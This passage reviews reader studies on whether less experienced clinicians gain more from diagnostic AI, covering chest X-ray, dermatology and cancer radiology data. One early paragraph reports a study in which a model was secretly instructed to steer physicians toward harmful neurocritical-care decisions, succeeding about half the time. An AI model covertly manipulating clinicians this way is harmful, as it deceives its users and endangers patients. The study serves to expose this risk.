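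The average gain from language model help as a whole can fall with experience. In *The Expertise Paradox*, a study of brain MRI, the share of cases in which readers had the right diagnosis among their top three rose with AI help by about 19 percentage points for neurology and neurosurgery residents, 15 for radiology residents and 4 for neuroradiologists. The negative relation between experience and gain was statistically significant (P = 0.005). AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* reports that the language model was more accurate when experienced readers supplied the findings, so the experts gained less despite getting better advice. But neuroradiologists were already right on 83.1% of cases without help, which left them little room to improve. The study also compared AI help only with no help, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came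 from the model's explanations.

Experience does not always protect clinicians from wrong advice either. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) secretly instructed a model to steer 225 physicians with expertise in neurocritical care towards harmful decisions in that field. The physicians made harmful decisions at 49% of the targeted points, compared with 2% when the same model was set up to help, and clinical experience gave no clear protection. A model that adapts its arguments during a conversation is harder to resist than a fixed paragraph beside a scan.

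## What studies of AI predictions without explanations found about experience

Most research on how experience affects the use of diagnostic AI doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. Participants diagnose cases alone and with the AI's output, which is often just a prediction, and the researchers compare how much different groups improve. People often cite these studies when discussing who benefits from explanations, and researchers conducting such studies also cite work on explanations. In *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (2024), Krakowski, Kim and colleagues found that AI helped clinicians with little dermatology training most, and called this consistent with earlier work in radiology. They cited an experiment by Gaube and colleagues that tested whether explanatory arrows on the X-ray helped.

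Studies of AI predictions without explanations measure the benefit of the AI, not of explanations. They are more numerous than studies of explanations and include some of the largest samples and most careful methods in the field, so they can show whether experience predicts how much clinicians benefit from a prediction. They can also show how much room for improvement remains after clinicians see the prediction.

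### 140 radiologists and 15 chest X-ray findings

Yu and colleagues ran the most thorough test. Their 140 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients and gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 findings, such as fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart or a broken rib. The AI did the same, with no heat map or other explanation. The correct answer was the average probability given by five specialists in chest radiology, each with at least ten years of experience. A radiologist's error was the distance between their probability and that average.

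The study combined two experiments. In one, 107 radiologists from teleradiology companies read 60 cases each, half with AI and half without. In the other, 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 cases in four sessions at least two weeks apart, with and without AI and with and without the patient's history. The order of the conditions was random in both, so practice can't explain the results.

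After the experiment, 136 of the radiologists answered questions about their background. Yu and colleagues tested three possible predictors of gain:

- more than six years of experience, which was the median
- a subspecialty in chest radiology, which 35 of them had
- previous use of AI tools, which 73 of them reported

The researchers shrank each radiologist's measured gain towards the group average. They first estimated how much the true gains varied, by taking the variance of the measured gains and subtracting the part that measurement error would produce. If *τ*² is that estimate, *m* the average gain, *g* a radiologist's measured gain and *s* its standard error, the adjusted gain is

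$$\frac{\tau^2 g + s^2 m}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

The adjustment moves each radiologist's measured gain toward the average, by very little if the measurement is precise and most of the way if it is noisy. The adjusted gains still ranged from −1.3 to 1.4 points of error. Unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so AI could noticeably change a radiologist's rank among colleagues.

As a benchmark, Yu and colleagues split the radiologists by their own adjusted gains. The upper half gained 0.47 points and the lower half lost 0.36, a difference of 0.83. The extremely small P-value they report for this difference means little, because sorting any list of numbers and cutting it in the middle produces halves with different averages. The difference is useful as an upper limit on what a predictor could achieve.

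Years of experience, subspecialty and AI experience did not predict which radiologists gained more from AI predictions. The researchers fitted a model with all three characteristics to half of the radiologists and used it to predict gains in the other half, then swapped the halves. Radiologists with low predicted gains improved by 0.09 points, and those with high predicted gains improved by 0.07. None of the characteristics predicted the overall gain when tested alone either, whether the researchers measured it by error or by AUC.

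These results rule out a very good predictor but not a weak one. The published intervals imply that the difference between the two predicted groups is uncertain by about 0.45 points either way, so the data are still consistent with a model that sorts half as well as a perfect one. For years of experience alone, splitting 136 radiologists at the median gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.3 with measured gain. The pooled estimate of the correlation between experience and gain from explanations in the melanoma studies was 0.11. If the true correlation were that small, a test like this would miss it more than 80% of the time.

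### Skill and the AI's own errors

Yu and colleagues found that radiologists' unaided skill didn't significantly predict their gain from AI across all findings when they measured skill and gain on separate cases. When they divided the readings into five bands from the lowest unaided error to the highest, the average gains were −0.25, −0.21, 0.59, 0.30 and −0.42 points, with no steady trend.

The results for individual findings are less clear than the paper suggests. Unaided error was related to gain for lesions (P = 0.003), for whether the X-ray was abnormal (P = 0.005) and for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung (P = 0.016). The researchers conclude that skill predicts gain poorly for individual findings too, after correcting for testing 15 of them. However, their method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, compares the smallest P-value with 0.05/15, or 0.0033, and the next smallest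 with twice that, or 0.0067, so the relations for lesions and for abnormal X-rays both remain significant. Skill may therefore predict gain for some findings, even though it doesn't overall.

The AI's accuracy predicted how much radiologists benefited from its help much better than any characteristic of the radiologists did. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the correct one, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. It rose by 1.5 points when the AI was off by 20 to 40, and by 17 points in the rare cases when the AI was off by more than 80. The average gain was close to zero because larger losses on fewer bad predictions nearly cancelled out small gains on many good ones. Yu and colleagues warn that the cases the AI got badly wrong may also have differed in other ways.

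The researchers analysed experience and AI error separately and report no test of whether more experienced radiologists were less affected by the AI's errors. Other researchers can request the data and run that test.

### Reviews in which less experienced readers gain most

Reviews of AI assistance usually reach a different conclusion. Krakowski and colleagues pooled ten studies of skin cancer diagnosis and compared dermatologists, residents and a mixed group of general practitioners, nurse practitioners, medical students and doctors from other specialties. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, grouped readers by years of experience in 13 studies. The table shows balanced accuracy, calculated from their pooled sensitivities and specificities.

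| Review | Readers | Unaided | With AI | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | Dermatologists | 80.5% | 86.9% | 6.4 |
| Skin cancer | Residents | 79.0% | 86.5% | 7.5 |
| Skin cancer | Other clinicians | 68.2% | 80.1% | 11.9 |
| Cancer radiology | 10 or more years | 82.5% | 89.0% | 6.5 |
| Cancer radiology | 5 to 9 years | 71.0% | 83.0% | 12.0 |
| Cancer radiology | Under 5 years | 75.0% | 84.0% | 9.0 |

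In the skin cancer review, the gain from AI differed mainly between people who work in dermatology and people who mostly don't. Residents gained only about a point more than dermatologists, while the other clinicians' gain in sensitivity was 8.3 points larger than dermatologists'. Krakowski and colleagues tested whether each group improved, not whether some groups improved more than others, but the published P-values imply an interval of roughly −1 to 18 points for the 8.3-point difference.

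The pattern is also weaker when measured in odds. AI multiplied the odds of correctly judging a harmless lesion to be harmless by about 1.8 in all three groups. It multiplied the odds of recognising a cancer by 1.4 among dermatologists, 1.7 among residents and 1.9 among the others. Part of the larger percentage-point gain among residents and the others therefore comes from their lower starting accuracy.

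Each row of the table also combines a different set of studies, with different AI systems and different images. Seven studies provided data on dermatologists, but only four on the other clinicians. In the cancer radiology review, readers with under five years of experience did better unaided than those with five to nine, which probably reflects the tasks in each set of studies more than the readers. That middle group also gained the most from AI, so the review doesn't show that the benefit declines steadily with experience.

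Zhao and colleagues warn that many of their brackets included only one reader from a given study. Seven of the 34 studies in the full review had only two readers. If one junior and one senior radiologist gain different amounts, it is impossible to tell whether experience is the reason, however many images they read. The counts also look incomplete. Zhao and colleagues excluded any study whose readers all fell into one bracket, so 13 studies should supply at least 26 sets of results, but the brackets include only 23.

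In the review's better examples, AI did help juniors more. In a study of 18 readers looking for lung cancer on chest X-rays, AI raised the sensitivity of those with under five years of experience to about the level of those with ten or more. In a CT study with three junior and three more experienced radiologists, the juniors improved more in both sensitivity and specificity.

Research on fractures shows a similar pattern. Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz (2026), in their review *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, report large gains in sensitivity for emergency physicians and junior radiology residents, small to moderate gains for general radiologists and minimal gains for specialists in bones and joints. Experts sometimes benefited in other ways, such as reading faster. The reviewers judged the size of these gains themselves, without pooling any numbers or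 formally scoring the quality of the studies. The groups they compare again differ mainly in their training for the task.

Counting studies gives a more mixed result. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, which covers skin cancer, nine of 11 studies of AI assistance found an improvement, and in six of those the percentage improvement was greater among generalists. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*, a review of chest imaging, cites studies in which less experienced physicians benefited more and others in which more experienced physicians did. One of the latter found no significant improvement among its less experienced readers, possibly because the study was small and their results varied widely.

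### DermFM-Zero's 1,100 clinicians

*DermFM-Zero* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three reader studies of a dermatology AI with over 1,100 clinicians. Of these, 1,090 worked without the AI, and their scores were used only for comparison with the AI's own. The evidence on who benefits from AI therefore comes from the 64 clinicians who had its help.

One study included 30 general practitioners, who diagnosed photographs of 98 skin conditions. The share of cases in which their top three diagnoses included the right one rose from 27% to 48% after they saw the AI's three most likely diagnoses. This is a large gain, but the study had no specialists for comparison.

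The other 34 diagnosed lesions suspected of being cancer. The 18 non-experts were residents and generalists, and the 16 experts were board-certified dermatologists.

| | Unaided | With AI | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, non-experts | 45.0% | 58.6% | 13.6 |
| Diagnosis, experts | 54.9% | 64.8% | 9.9 |
| Appropriate management, non-experts | 66.6% | 69.5% | 2.9 |
| Appropriate management, experts | 73.6% | 75.9% | 2.3 |

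The DermFM-Zero paper calls this a "profound" skill-leveling effect. With AI, the non-experts did better than unaided experts, but the experts also improved with AI, so the gap narrowed only from 9.9 points to 6.2. Judging by the P-values, the non-experts' extra gain of 3.7 points is uncertain by about 10 points either way. For decisions about what to do with the lesion, the two groups gained almost the same amount.

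Among the 1,090 unaided clinicians, accuracy rose with experience, but most of the improvement came early. General practitioners were right on 59.6% of cases and dermatologists on 69.4%. Clinicians with three to ten years of experience in dermatology scored about 73.1%, and those with more than ten years scored about 73.6%.

### How both findings can hold

That flat curve helps explain why reviews find larger gains among novices while Yu and colleagues found no effect of experience. The reviews mostly compare people trained in a task with untrained people, whereas Yu and colleagues compared two groups of radiologists, split at six years of experience.

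Whether a study detects an effect of experience can depend on which readers it compares. If AI predictions let every reader correct a quarter of their errors, a general practitioner who is right on 60% of cases gains 10 percentage points, a specialist at 84% gains 4, and a specialist with a longer career at 86% gains 3.5. If individual gains have a standard deviation of 10 points, a study needs about 44 readers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the general practitioners and the first group of specialists. It needs about 6,300 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference between the two groups of specialists.

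In a Chinese study, *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 111 radiologists read 50 X-rays alone and then 50 different ones with AI.

| Radiologists | Number | Score unaided | Score with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 50 | 593 | 613 | 20 |
| Intermediate | 32 | 597 | 622 | 25 |
| Senior | 29 | 599 | 616 | 17 |

The seniors were barely better than the juniors at the start, and the gains did not clearly rise or fall with experience. The size of the gains is unreliable because the second set of X-rays may have been easier or harder than the first. But all three groups had the same change of cases, so comparing their gains with each other is more reliable.

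Differences in skill can't be the whole explanation. Yu and colleagues tested directly whether readers with lower unaided skill gained more, and found no sign of it across all 15 findings. One likely reason is that their AI gave almost no average benefit by their measure. An AI that corrects a quarter of everyone's errors helps weak readers more because they make more errors, but an AI whose good and bad advice cancel out gives them no advantage. By contrast, average accuracy clearly rose in the skin cancer review and the DermFM-Zero studies.

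In nine of the 12 studies that Krakowski and colleagues reviewed, readers diagnosed each case first without AI and then with it, so some of the novices' extra gain may have come from reading the case a second time. Yu and colleagues removed this effect by randomising the order, and they also avoided regression to the mean.

Yu and colleagues say their findings challenge the earlier reports that experience matters. The findings are evidence against using years in practice to choose which radiologists should have AI. They are much weaker evidence on whether general practitioners gain more than dermatologists, because no general practitioners took part. Yu and colleagues suggest that hospitals measure each radiologist's gain on a set of test cases before deciding who should have the AI.

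Researchers can also group readers by skill instead of years of experience. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, 41 readers first completed three introductory levels on a training website, and their scores placed 11 in a low, 21 in a medium and 9 in a high experience group. These scores measure skill at the task directly, without reusing the test cases that measure the gain. With groups this small, though, only very large differences in gain would show up.

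### Gain from AI and gain from explanations can differ

Even if researchers settled who gains most from predictions, a hospital couldn't infer from that who should see explanations. As experience increases, the gain from predictions and the gain from explanations can change in opposite directions, as in this invented example.

| | Unaided | With predictions | With explanations | Gain from AI | Gain from explanations |
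|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 60% | 75% | 74% | 15 | −1 |
| Experts | 80% | 83% | 87% | 3 | 4 |

The novices accept nearly every prediction, so they gain a lot from the AI and have little use for its reasons. The experts ignore many predictions until they can check the reasons, so most of their gain comes when explanations are added. A study that showed clinicians only predictions would suggest that AI mainly helps novices, as would one that compared only the first and last stages, between which novices gain 14 points and experts 7. A hospital that relied on either study would give explanations to novices, although experts benefit more from them.

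The reverse is also possible, if explanations mainly give novices knowledge that specialists already have. The results of Yu and colleagues and the reviews don't favour either possibility. Chanda and colleagues claimed to see the first pattern in their 2024 melanoma study, but they directly tested only the experts' gain from explanations.

Chance can also make clinicians who gain more from AI predictions appear to gain less from explanations, because a lucky score with predictions alone raises the first gain and lowers the second. If chance affects scores at all three stages equally and independently, the chance errors in the two gains have a correlation of −0.5. To compare the two gains, researchers need large groups at every level of experience, or separate sets of cases for each gain.

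Some of these studies don't isolate the effect of predictions either. In 15 of the 34 studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, the AI marked suspicious regions with colours, boxes or heat maps, usually with a probability. If a mark helps show why the AI suspects cancer, the measured benefit combines the effects of the prediction and the explanation. In the skin cancer review, two of the 12 studies showed readers similar images as an explanation, and the rest gave none.

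The researchers with the cleanest data on AI predictions leave explanations to future work. Yu and colleagues suggest that explanations might help radiologists recognise inaccurate predictions, but warn that the extra information could add to their mental workload. The DermFM-Zero team built a method for naming the visual concepts behind the AI's diagnoses, such as "pigment network", but didn't show those concepts to the clinicians in its reader studies.

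One study in the cancer radiology review, Tang and colleagues (2023), did vary what readers saw. It tested three versions of a chest X-ray system: text alone, text with a confidence score, and text with a confidence score and marks on the image. Comparing the last two isolates the effect of the marks. But only two of the ten readers were trainees, too few to show whether the marks helped beginners more than experienced radiologists.
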